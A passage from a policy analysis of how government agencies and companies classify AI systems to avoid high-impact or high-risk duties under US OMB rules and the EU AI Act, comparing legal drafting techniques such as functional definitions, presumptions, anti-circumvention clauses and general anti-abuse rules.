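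A use of AI is "high-impact" under the memorandum if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to services or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt safeguards for these uses, including testing, an impact assessment, monitoring and, where appropriate, a way to appeal. They had to stop any use that did not comply, unless their chief AI officer had waived a requirement.

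OMB presumes that certain uses of AI are high-impact, such as identifying criminal suspects or screening applicants for federal jobs. An agency that disagrees must document its decision and publish a summary with its reasons.

The memorandum does not specify how important a factor must be to count as "a principal basis". Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* argues that the same phrase in the previous administration's rules, because it says "a" principal basis, requires only an important factor, not the predominant one. OMB states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency should not be able to exempt a tool merely because an official checks its output.

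OMB applies the presumption only to listed uses where the AI "serves as a principal basis" for the decision, and whether it does is usually the point in dispute. An agency that considers its tool a minor factor could argue that the presumption never applied, label the tool "not high-impact" and give no reasons. The recorded exemptions may therefore understate the number that agencies claim.

One possible example is a tool that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is developing to give a first score to essays from applicants for nursing and other health scholarships. HHS put it in the category needing extra safeguards in 2024. In 2025 the department listed it as neither high-impact nor presumed to be, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*

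### Counting the exemptions

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 3,611 AI uses that agencies reported for 2025. The agencies labelled 445 of them high-impact and another 110 "presumed high-impact" but not actually high-impact. The figures for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) come from FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) and cover only active uses.

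| Inventory | High-impact | Presumed high-impact, then exempted | Exempted share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reporting agencies | 445 | 110 | 20% |
| DHS, January 2026 | 51 | 46 | 47% |
| HHS | 2 | 13 | 87% |

The differences between agencies are large enough to deserve scrutiny, but they do not prove avoidance. HHS may have many tools that only sort paperwork. It did not answer FedScoop's questions, and its published reasons are often only two sentences long.

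### Three written reasons

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, uses a Palantir tool called ELITE to extract addresses from criminal records and warrants. In its inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, DHS argues that the tool only produces standardised addresses, that officers validate them, and that enforcement decisions rest on the full investigation. Under OMB's rules, the officers' checks should not be enough to exempt the tool. The argument that it only extracts data is stronger, and resembles the case for exempting a CV parser. But an address can determine which door officers knock on, and DHS describes the output as "enriched leads".

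HHS has a stronger case for exempting another Palantir system. When border officials separate a child from a parent, they send HHS's refugee office a block of free text about the parent. The system extracts the details so that staff can see whether anything is missing. HHS called it safety-impacting in 2024 but exempted it in 2025 as "narrowly focused on extracting key data points". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, objects that a tool handling such cases has very little margin for error.

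The refugee office also receives hundreds of reports a day about the safety of children it has released. In 2024 it described an AI tool that reviewed these reports and recommended which to handle first. A very similar entry for 2025 lists extracting data and checking that forms are complete, but not setting priorities, and HHS exempted it. The new category may be right if the office dropped the ranking, because that would make the tool less influential, but if staff still work from a ranked list, only the description changed. Someone would have to look at the software to find out which happened, because it isn't clear from the two entries.

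### The same systems under two sets of rules

A before-and-after comparison is more informative than a single count. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 federal inventories by agency and name. Among the uses that agencies had labeled as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label in 2025 and 32 lost it. For more than half of those 32, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Another eight uses gained the label.

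Agencies kept 85% of the labels, which is some reassurance. But downgrades outnumbered upgrades by four to one, which suggests a systematic cause, because we would expect random errors in both years to produce about as many of each. The cause could be avoidance, but agencies may also have corrected overcautious labels from 2024 or responded to changes in the rules. Brookings describes the old threshold as AI that would "control or significantly influence" outcomes, which sounds broader than the new one. However, the 2024 definition of a rights-impacting use already contained the words "a principal basis", so the new wording probably explains only some of the downgrades.

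Matching by name also misses the most relevant cases, in which an agency renames a system when it changes the description, as HHS may have done with the child safety reports.

DHS revised its inventory again in July 2026. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department's border agency downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted its published information about safeguards. ICE moved a licence-plate reader that had been in operation since September 2025 from deployment back to "pilot", a status that can exempt a tool from the minimum safeguards. But DHS also upgraded one airport screening tool to high-impact.

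Agencies may have had little reason to seek exemptions, because many did not report the safeguards anyway. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information. AI Analytics reports that about 71% of entries for each safeguard were blank across all 445 high-impact uses. That figure is harder to interpret because OMB's reporting instructions, *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), require the information only for fully deployed uses. A blank field also does not prove that an agency skipped the safeguard. Still, an agency gains less from an exemption if it can leave the form incomplete and keep using the tool. A low exemption rate may therefore reflect weak enforcement as much as honest classification.

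Critics want a broader test. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it is much easier to tell whether AI is part of a decision-making process than whether it is a principal basis for the decision (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). This test would be easier to apply consistently, and therefore easier to measure, but it would also cover a lot of minor office software.

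### Uncertainty or avoidance?

A company that puts its system in the wrong category may have misunderstood the law. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, assessed 106 company AI systems under the draft AI Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not to be, and could not decide on the other 40%. The share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, and a company could have classified every unclear system as not high-risk without being dishonest.

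That study predates the final Act, including the Article 6(3) filter, so its percentages are a poor guide to the present. Repeating it with the Commission's draft guidelines would show how much of the uncertainty the guidelines remove.

Surveys that ask companies directly are hard to interpret because companies' incentives change once a law applies. When appliedAI and its partners surveyed 113 European AI start-ups in 2022, 33% expected their systems to be high-risk, compared with the 5–15% that the Commission had assumed. While legislators are still negotiating, a company has reason to exaggerate how much a law will cover, as banks probably exaggerated their compliance costs. Once the law applies, the company has reason to understate its coverage. A fall in the share of companies reporting high-risk systems would therefore be weak evidence that they had redesigned their products.

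The direction of errors is more revealing. Companies that are confused about the rules should classify some systems too strictly and others too leniently, while companies that are avoiding duties should err mostly on the lenient side, especially where compliance is expensive. Researchers could test this by having independent experts classify systems from their technical files, without seeing the companies' conclusions, and then comparing the two sets of classifications. Lenient errors could still have innocent causes, such as optimism about one's own product, but those causes would be hard to credit if the errors became more common as compliance costs rose.

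### What better data would need

The AI Act will provide a limited form of public register for exempted systems, which would be useful mainly as a sampling frame. An authority that drew 400 entries at random and examined the files could estimate the share of wrong exemptions to within about five percentage points. But the register would not include software that companies conclude is not AI or does not serve a listed use. To cover that software, the authority would need a second sample from the market, for example from the products that employers say they use to hire people.

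Classification files from before and after a rule takes effect would show what companies changed. For the AI Act, researchers need to collect the baseline before December 2027, when the duties for listed uses begin. Part of that baseline is already public, because vendors describe their products on their websites. If a vendor advertised "candidate ranking" in 2025 and "application organisation" in 2028, a researcher could obtain both versions and run the same 1,000 CVs through them. Identical rankings would indicate that only the label had changed.

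Override logs are needed where an exemption depends on a person's judgement. DHS could publish how often ICE officers reject an address from ELITE and what they check first. An employer could publish similar records, which would show whether its human review is only nominal. These logs are the most sensitive of the three kinds of data because they show how individual employees work and could help applicants sue. Companies are therefore unlikely to publish them voluntarily, but an authority could inspect them in confidence and release only the totals.

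## Which legal drafting techniques limit avoidance, and what do they cost?

Legislators usually combine several drafting techniques to discourage avoidance. In the inequality used earlier, restructuring pays when S > R + p × (F + T), where S is the compliance cost saved, R is the cost of restructuring, p is the probability that an authority detects and rejects the arrangement, F is the fine and T is the cost of a late retrofit. A drafter can make restructuring less attractive by reducing S or raising any of the other terms. Each technique also imposes costs on firms that never meant to avoid the law.

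### Functional definitions

A functional definition describes what a system or company does, so changing its label doesn't change whether the rule applies. The AI Act uses one in its rules on facial recognition. It bans most police use of "real-time" biometric identification in public places but allows later searches of recorded footage under lighter conditions. A police force could try to escape the ban by storing each image for a minute before searching it. To prevent this, the definition of "real-time", as Osborne Clarke reproduce it, includes "limited short delays in order to avoid circumvention".

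The definition does not set a time limit in seconds. If the limit were 60 seconds, a developer could build a system that waits 61 and falls outside the definition. But without a limit, a police force that searches its footage after 20 minutes cannot be sure which rules apply.

Functional definitions mainly raise R, because a firm has to change the facts and not only the documents. Suppose compliance costs the vendor of the applicant scorer €40,400, and new documents and contracts cost €10,000. If rewriting the documents takes the product out of the category, the vendor saves €30,400, not counting the risk of detection. If the vendor has to rebuild the product for €50,000, compliance is cheaper.

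The weakness of functional definitions, which assign roles by what a firm does, is that someone has to establish the facts. Article 28(10) of the GDPR makes a processor a controller when it decides the purposes of processing, whatever its contract says, but an authority must first find out who decided. Honest firms also lose some certainty because they can't determine their role from a contract. The AI Act is only partly functional, because classification depends on the intended purpose, which the provider specifies.

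### Counting linked systems and companies together

Aggregation rules combine things a firm has separated. The European Commission's draft guidelines would treat several AI systems as one if their "joint outputs materially influence an individual decision". California's SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's, and accounting rules require banks to consolidate companies they control.

If the rule works, splitting a system or company only on paper saves the firm nothing (S falls to zero). The firm can still save by actually separating the parts, but that usually means giving up control or profit.

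A rule that treats linked systems or companies as one depends on which links it counts. A test based on control, for example, misses joint projects between independent companies. Part of the burden falls on suppliers who can't see the whole arrangement. A company might sell the same CV parser to 300 employers, one of which connects it to a scoring model. It would be harsh to hold the seller responsible for that one connection. Drafters can reduce this burden by placing the duties on whoever connects the parts, as Article 25 of the AI Act does when a customer gives a system a new, high-risk purpose.

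### Presumptions that the firm can rebut

A rebuttable presumption makes the firm prove that it is not covered. The AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject arguments it considers insufficiently substantiated.

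Presumptions raise p, the probability of detection, by reducing the authority's work. For example, suppose an authority has 2,000 hours a year and 500 vendors to supervise. If it needs 200 hours to prove that one vendor's score influences decisions, it can pursue ten vendors, or 2%. If the vendor has to prove that it doesn't, and the authority needs only 20 hours to check the evidence, it can examine 100, or 20%. The presumption alone would therefore bring p close to the 22% at which a €100,000 fine made restructuring unprofitable in the earlier calculation.

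A presumption needs a trigger that an authority can observe from outside. Training compute is fairly suitable, and so is the fact that a tool scores each applicant. The Platform Work Directive's presumption is less predictable because it depends on signs of control under each country's law. The presumption must also be hard to rebut. If a signed statement that "our recruiters decide" were enough, firms could sign one without changing how they hire.

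A rebuttable presumption can produce wrong results for firms with poor records. A small employer whose recruiters read every file but kept no log of it could fail to rebut the presumption, while a large employer with well-kept records of superficial review could succeed.

### Backstops that no design can remove

Some rules apply unless the firm changes the regulated activity itself. Under the AI Act's profiling exception, for example, the vendor of a high-risk scoring tool can leave that category only if the tool stops evaluating people.

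However, the backstop applies only to systems covered by Annex III. A vendor that expects to lose the argument about influence can instead argue that its tool is not intended for hiring, or that counting qualifications does not evaluate anyone.

A fixed rule also covers some harmless tools, and the AI Act makes this hard to correct. Under Article 6(6), the Commission may add to or modify the four conditions of the Article 6(3) filter when it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that some systems listed in Annex III pose no significant risk. Under Article 6(7), it must delete a condition if the evidence shows that deletion is necessary to maintain protection. Both powers cover only these conditions, and the profiling exception is in a separate subparagraph, so the Commission apparently cannot relax it for a harmless profiling tool. It could remove the whole use from Annex III, which would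 also exempt the dangerous tools, or ask Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

That rigidity seems acceptable for hiring and credit, where vendors would otherwise lobby for one exception after another. The backstop is useful mainly because it leaves them little to argue about.

### Documenting and registering a claimed exemption

The AI Act lets providers exempt their own systems through the filter, but they must put the exemption on record. Article 6(4) requires the provider to document its assessment before the system goes on the market or into service, and to give the document to a national authority on request. Article 49(2) requires the provider to register itself and the system in an EU database.

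According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, the assessment should cover the system's intended purpose, why it falls under a listed use, which filter condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. A vendor that exempts its CV parser would have to explain in writing why turning CVs into a table does not amount to judging applicants.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing the registration duty for exempted systems. The European Parliament and Council kept it, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but removed the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of member states where the system is available from the form. Providers must still give their details, the system's name, purpose and status, and the filter condition they claim.

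A visitor to the database will therefore be able to see that a vendor considers its parser a "narrow procedural task", but not why. Deleting the summary saves the provider little work, since it must still write down its reasons for the file. Outsiders lose more, because a journalist or a competitor could have spotted a weak justification in the summary, whereas the full assessment goes only to authorities that ask for it. The Commission encourages deployers to check the database before they buy, so an employer could still ask the vendor for its reasons.

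Registration lowers S a little, because the provider of an exempted system still has some work to do, and it raises p by giving authorities a list to check. But it applies only to providers that rely on the filter.

The fines for failing to register an exempted system are also uneven. Article 99(4) sets a ceiling of €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches of providers' obligations under Article 16. Those obligations include registering high-risk systems under Article 49(1) but not exempted ones under Article 49(2), so national law has to set the penalty for failing to register the latter. However, the Commission's AI Office can apply the €15 million ceiling to a breach of any applicable provision in the systems it supervises, such as a hiring tool whose vendor also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A vendor that builds on someone else's model could face a much smaller fine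 for the same omission, depending on the country.

A provider that does keep a file has reason to write it carefully, because it can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate circumvention

Under Article 80 of the AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an authority with "sufficient reason" to think that a system claimed to be exempt is high-risk must evaluate it under the filter's conditions and the Commission's guidelines. Because authorities have to use the guidelines, they carry more weight than their non-binding status suggests, although a court may still disagree.

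If the system turns out to be high-risk, the authority orders the provider to bring it into compliance by a deadline. The provider must correct every affected system that it has made available in the EU. From this point, the provider's motive matters:

- A provider that made an honest mistake faces a fine under Article 99 if it misses the deadline. The authority can then also restrict the system or take it off the market.
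- A provider that misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements faces a fine even if it corrects the system in time.

The text seems to give an honest provider until the deadline to correct its mistake before it can be fined, but does not say so explicitly. The system was high-risk all along, so the provider was in breach from the day it launched, and Article 99(4) covers such breaches. But if every misclassification led to an immediate fine, the two provisions on fines in Article 80 would have little purpose.

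This leniency is fair to vendors that misread an unclear law. It also helps those that misread it on purpose, if nobody can prove the purpose. Let q be the probability that an authority which has detected the misclassification can also prove intent. The expected fine is then q × F, and restructuring pays when

S > R + p × (q × F + T)

The table keeps the costs of €40,400 for compliance and €10,000 for paperwork, with a maximum fine of €3 million.

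| Chance of proving intent (q) | Expected fine if detected | Break-even probability of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | €0 | 75% |
| 10% | €300,000 | 8.9% |
| 50% | €1.5 million | 2.0% |
| 100% | €3 million | 1.0% |

If authorities can never prove intent, the vendor may as well wait until someone orders it to comply. But even a one-in-ten chance of proving intent reduces the break-even probability from 75% to about 9%, provided authorities then fine near the ceiling. They may well fine less, since Article 99(7) requires them to weigh all the circumstances, including the number of people affected, the money gained, the provider's cooperation and whether it acted intentionally or negligently.

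### How an authority could prove intent

Few firms write down that they are escaping a law, so an authority will usually have to infer intent from a sequence of events. The former Cigna official who spoke of a "legal gray zone" did so to journalists, years after the program began.

The file required by Article 6(4) should help because the vendor must prepare it before launch. If the vendor's engineers call the product a "candidate ranker" in March and its lawyers call it an "application organiser" in April, but the code has not changed, the vendor probably changed only the label. Sales material promising "the same results without AI Act duties" would be stronger evidence. A missing file is weaker evidence, since a disorganised company might have forgotten it, but it makes a later claim of careful good faith hard to believe.

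An authority could also ask what else the change achieved. A vendor that splits its scorer into three counting tools might say the split makes maintenance easier. That explanation is weak if all customers buy the three tools together and the vendor never updates one without the others.

The European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office power to enter business premises, examine records, question staff and order a company to preserve documents. These powers apply to the systems the Office supervises. Preservation orders are important because the most revealing evidence of avoidance is probably in old drafts and messages.

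Cases with mixed motives, such as a vendor removing a feature partly to save computing costs and partly to leave the high-risk category, are harder to judge because Article 80 does not specify whether circumvention must be the only purpose, the main one or just one among several. Lawful avoidance is safe under any of these readings, because the provision requires both a wrong classification and a purpose of circumvention. A vendor that replaces its scorer with a tool for booking interview rooms has classified the new tool correctly, even if it made the change entirely to escape the Act.

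The provision also covers only exemptions claimed through the filter. If a vendor wrongly denies that its tool has a listed purpose, the authority has to use its general powers and the ordinary fines for breaching provider duties. It would not have to prove intent, which would affect only the size of the fine, but it would first have to find the vendor without the help of a database entry. Legislators could offer the correction period only to providers that had a proper file before launch. This would make it harder for other vendors to plead an honest mistake, without disadvantaging careful ones.

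### A specific clause: the Digital Markets Act

Some laws name the avoidance tactics they are meant to stop. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", large companies that run services such as app stores, browsers and search engines. A company is presumed to be a gatekeeper if it passes thresholds for financial size and service use, including 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A company could try to stay below the user thresholds by dividing one service into several.

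Article 13(1) forbids a company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services by contractual, commercial, technical or other means to circumvent the thresholds. If a company does so anyway, the Commission can still designate it as a gatekeeper. This second rule is probably more useful because it removes the benefit of the split, S in the inequality.

Apple soon told the Commission that it ran five separate app stores, for the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple TV and Apple Watch, and three separate Safari browsers, for the iPhone, iPad and Mac. On that view, only the iPhone versions passed the thresholds.

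The Commission rejected both claims in September 2023. It found that the App Store and Safari each served the same purpose on every device, for both users and businesses, and designated each as a single service. It also cited Apple's advertising, which included the line "Same Safari. Different device." Apple challenged the App Store finding in the EU's General Court.

The Commission asked what Apple's services were for, so it did not need to show that Apple had divided them to escape the law. That would have been hard to show, because Apple had built separate software for different devices long before the DMA existed. The functional test therefore served the purpose of the anti-circumvention clause, although the clause may still discourage companies from splitting services later.

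The Commission accepted that the iPad's operating system, iPadOS, was separate from the iPhone's, and iPadOS did not meet the thresholds. The Commission still designated it in April 2024, after a market investigation, because it found that iPadOS had eleven times the required number of business users, was close to the threshold for end users, and was important to both groups. The DMA allows designation on qualitative grounds, so a company cannot rely on staying just below a numerical threshold to avoid it.

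An AI law could borrow both ideas. The Commission's rule on split AI systems appears only in draft guidelines, and a vendor may argue that the Act doesn't support it. A clause modelled on Article 13(1) would give the rule a basis in legislation. Engineers divide software into modules for good reasons, so the clause should stop a split from changing the classification without treating the split itself as wrongdoing.

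Specific clauses stop only the methods that drafters thought of, and a list of forbidden methods can imply that any method missing from it is allowed.

### General rules: tax abuse and abuse of rights

A general anti-avoidance rule covers methods that nobody foresaw. The UK has had one for tax, the general anti-abuse rule, since July 2013. It applies only if it would be reasonable to conclude from the circumstances that a tax advantage was the main purpose, or one of the main purposes, of an arrangement. The arrangement must also be abusive, which means that entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action".

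Lawyers call the second stage the "double reasonableness" test. A judge who finds an arrangement unreasonable must still decide whether anyone could reasonably take the opposite view. If two sensible tax advisers would disagree, the taxpayer wins. The law lists some signs of abuse, such as contrived steps and the exploitation of shortcomings in the rules, and places the burden of proof on the tax authority, HMRC. Before applying the rule, HMRC must get an opinion from an independent advisory panel, which a court must consider but need not follow.

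These safeguards protect ordinary tax planning but make the rule slow to apply. The panel published its first opinion in August 2017, four years after the rule took effect, finding that a scheme to reward company insiders with gold bullion was unreasonable. Nearly all the opinions published since have also gone against the taxpayer, and many concerned disguised pay. HMRC can extend an opinion to other taxpayers who used the same scheme. At first the rule only removed the tax advantage. Parliament added a penalty of 60% of that advantage in 2016, presumably because people who used these schemes otherwise risked little more than paying the tax they owed.

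The small number of opinions is poor evidence of how well the rule works. The rule may have deterred many schemes, which would leave no trace, or HMRC may have found other laws easier to use. The panel's results suggest that HMRC has chosen its cases cautiously.

EU law has a similar doctrine, abuse of rights, which the Court of Justice developed without a general statute. Its Emsland-Stärke judgment of 2000 concerned a German company that collected a subsidy for exporting potato and wheat starch products to Switzerland, although the goods soon returned unchanged. The Court held that abuse requires both that the company formally followed the rules without fulfilling their purpose and that it intended to gain an advantage by artificially creating the conditions for it.

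The Court has applied the doctrine well beyond farm subsidies. In Halifax (2006), a bank that could recover less than 5% of its value added tax had routed building work for its call centres through subsidiaries to recover the full amount. The Court held that authorities could tax such transactions as if the abusive steps had not taken place. In Kratzer (2016), it held that someone who applies for a job only to claim compensation for discrimination cannot rely on EU equality law.

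No court has yet had to decide whether the doctrine applies to the AI Act's categories. It might cover a vendor that artificially creates the conditions for an exemption by selling three counting tools under three contracts. But the Court also held in Halifax that a finding of abuse must not lead to a penalty without a clear and unambiguous legal basis. So under the doctrine alone, F is zero and a vendor that loses only has to comply. Article 80 provides a legal basis for a fine, but only for exemptions claimed through the filter.

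The double reasonableness test would probably sort the vendor's options fairly well. Replacing the scorer with a booking tool is clearly reasonable. Launching the scorer in November 2027 and then freezing its design is most likely reasonable too, because the legislators created that exemption and knew how firms would use it. Renaming the score an "insight" is hard to defend. But a general rule would be less predictable in AI law than in tax law. A tax advantage has an amount, and courts have been deciding cases about the purposes of tax law for decades. The AI Act has several purposes, including protecting rights and supporting innovation, and these can conflict.

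### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish precise rules, such as "more than 10^25 operations", from broad standards, such as "materially influence". A firm can design its product to stay just outside a precise rule. A broad standard has no exact threshold to design around, but this also makes it harder for an honest firm to know whether the law covers it.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two approaches. Legislators bear the cost of working out a rule in advance, while firms and courts bear the cost of applying a standard case by case. A rule is therefore worth the effort when the same situation comes up often. Hundreds of vendors sell software that scores job applicants, so legislators should decide in advance how to classify it. Joint ventures between two frontier developers are rare and each may be different, which favours a standard.

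This analysis needs adjusting when firms respond to the wording. Weisbach (1999), in *Formalism in the Tax Law*, defended broad anti-abuse standards partly because they keep the rules simple. Without such a standard, legislators have to close each gap with another rule, and each new rule creates new boundaries. Braithwaite (2002) argued in *Rules and Principles* that precise rules may be less certain than principles where the activity is complex, changes quickly and involves large economic interests. AI development seems to meet all three conditions.

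Vendors can fairly object that a broad standard gives officials discretion, so a start-up that can't afford a legal opinion may drop a harmless feature to be safe. For example, the narrow reading of the filter could plausibly lead one to remove relevance ranking from a search tool. Large vendors can pay for advice and survive a dispute, so vagueness may protect them from smaller competitors. Broad standards also don't stop avoidance if the firm supplies most of the facts, as the disagreement over Colorado's term "de minimis" showed.

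The most workable combination seems to be a clear rule for common cases, backed by a standard for unusual ones. The DMA sets a user threshold but lets the Commission designate services below it. Similarly, the AI Act lets the Commission designate a general-purpose model trained with less than 10^25 operations. The backstop is weaker for the uses listed in Annex III, because the Commission can add a use by delegated act but cannot designate a single vendor's tool that stays just outside the list.

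### Does ignoring human review discourage it?

Adding a human reviewer does not change how the AI Act classifies a system that scores applicants. This may give employers less reason to provide one. If reading 10,000 files takes 500 hours and leaves the system in the same category, an employer may decide to skip the review.

The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so an employer cannot leave it out. Article 22 of the GDPR and California's rules also still give employers a reason to conduct real review. An exemption for human review would benefit the vendor, which classifies the system and bears most of the costs, even though the employer decides whether recruiters read the files. If a promise of human review were enough to leave the category, the vendor would save €40,400 by stating in the manual that its customers review the system's output.

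Human control still matters at two other points, though neither gives an individual employer much incentive to maintain it. When the European Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, Article 7(2) requires it to consider how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override it. An authority setting a fine must also consider the organisational measures the firm had taken.

An employer whose recruiters read every file still has the same deployer duties as one whose recruiters approve a list in bulk. Legislators could reduce some of those duties for employers that prove their review works, for instance by showing that recruiters catch planted errors, while leaving the vendor's duties unchanged. That would reward effective review without letting anyone use it to leave the risk category. Authorities would have to check the proof, which is expensive, so this approach probably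 makes sense only for large employers.

### The techniques against four ways of avoiding the Act

The table applies each technique to four versions of the employer with 10,000 applicants:

- **Nominal reviewer:** a recruiter approves the scorer's top 200 in bulk.
- **Split modules:** the vendor divides the score among three counting tools.
- **Narrow purpose:** the vendor's documents exclude hiring, although customers use the tool for it.
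- **Foreign intermediary:** a company abroad runs the scorer and sends back 200 names.

The ratings are judgements about how well each drafting technique would work on its own if legislators drafted it sensibly, and not all describe the current AI Act. The narrow-purpose tactic is the hardest to stop because several drafting techniques apply only once a system has a listed use.

| Technique | Term it mainly changes | Nominal reviewer | Split modules | Narrow purpose | Foreign intermediary |
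|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional definition | Raises R | Strong, if logs exist | Partial, since it may not settle where one system ends | Strong, if actual use counts | Strong, if the place of the effect counts |
| Aggregation | Removes S | No effect | Strong | No effect | Strong for affiliates, weak for independent firms |
| Rebuttable presumption | Raises p | Strong, if the employer must prove real review | Strong, if it covers tools sold together | Partial, since consistent documents may rebut it | Strong, if the employer must obtain the logs |
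| Fixed backstop on profiling | Removes S | Strong | Partial, since a single count may not be profiling | No effect without a listed use | No effect if the system is outside the law's scope |
| Documentation and registration | Lowers S slightly, raises p | Weak, since the file describes plans | Partial, since it shows the exemption claimed for each tool | No effect if the vendor denies a listed use | Weak |
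| Specific clause | Removes S or raises F | Strong only if the clause names it | Strong | Partial, if intent needs proof | Strong only if the clause names it |
| General rule | Raises p, and F if it carries a penalty | Possible but slow | Possible but slow | Uncertain, since narrow purposes are often honest | Possible, if the foreign step is artificial |
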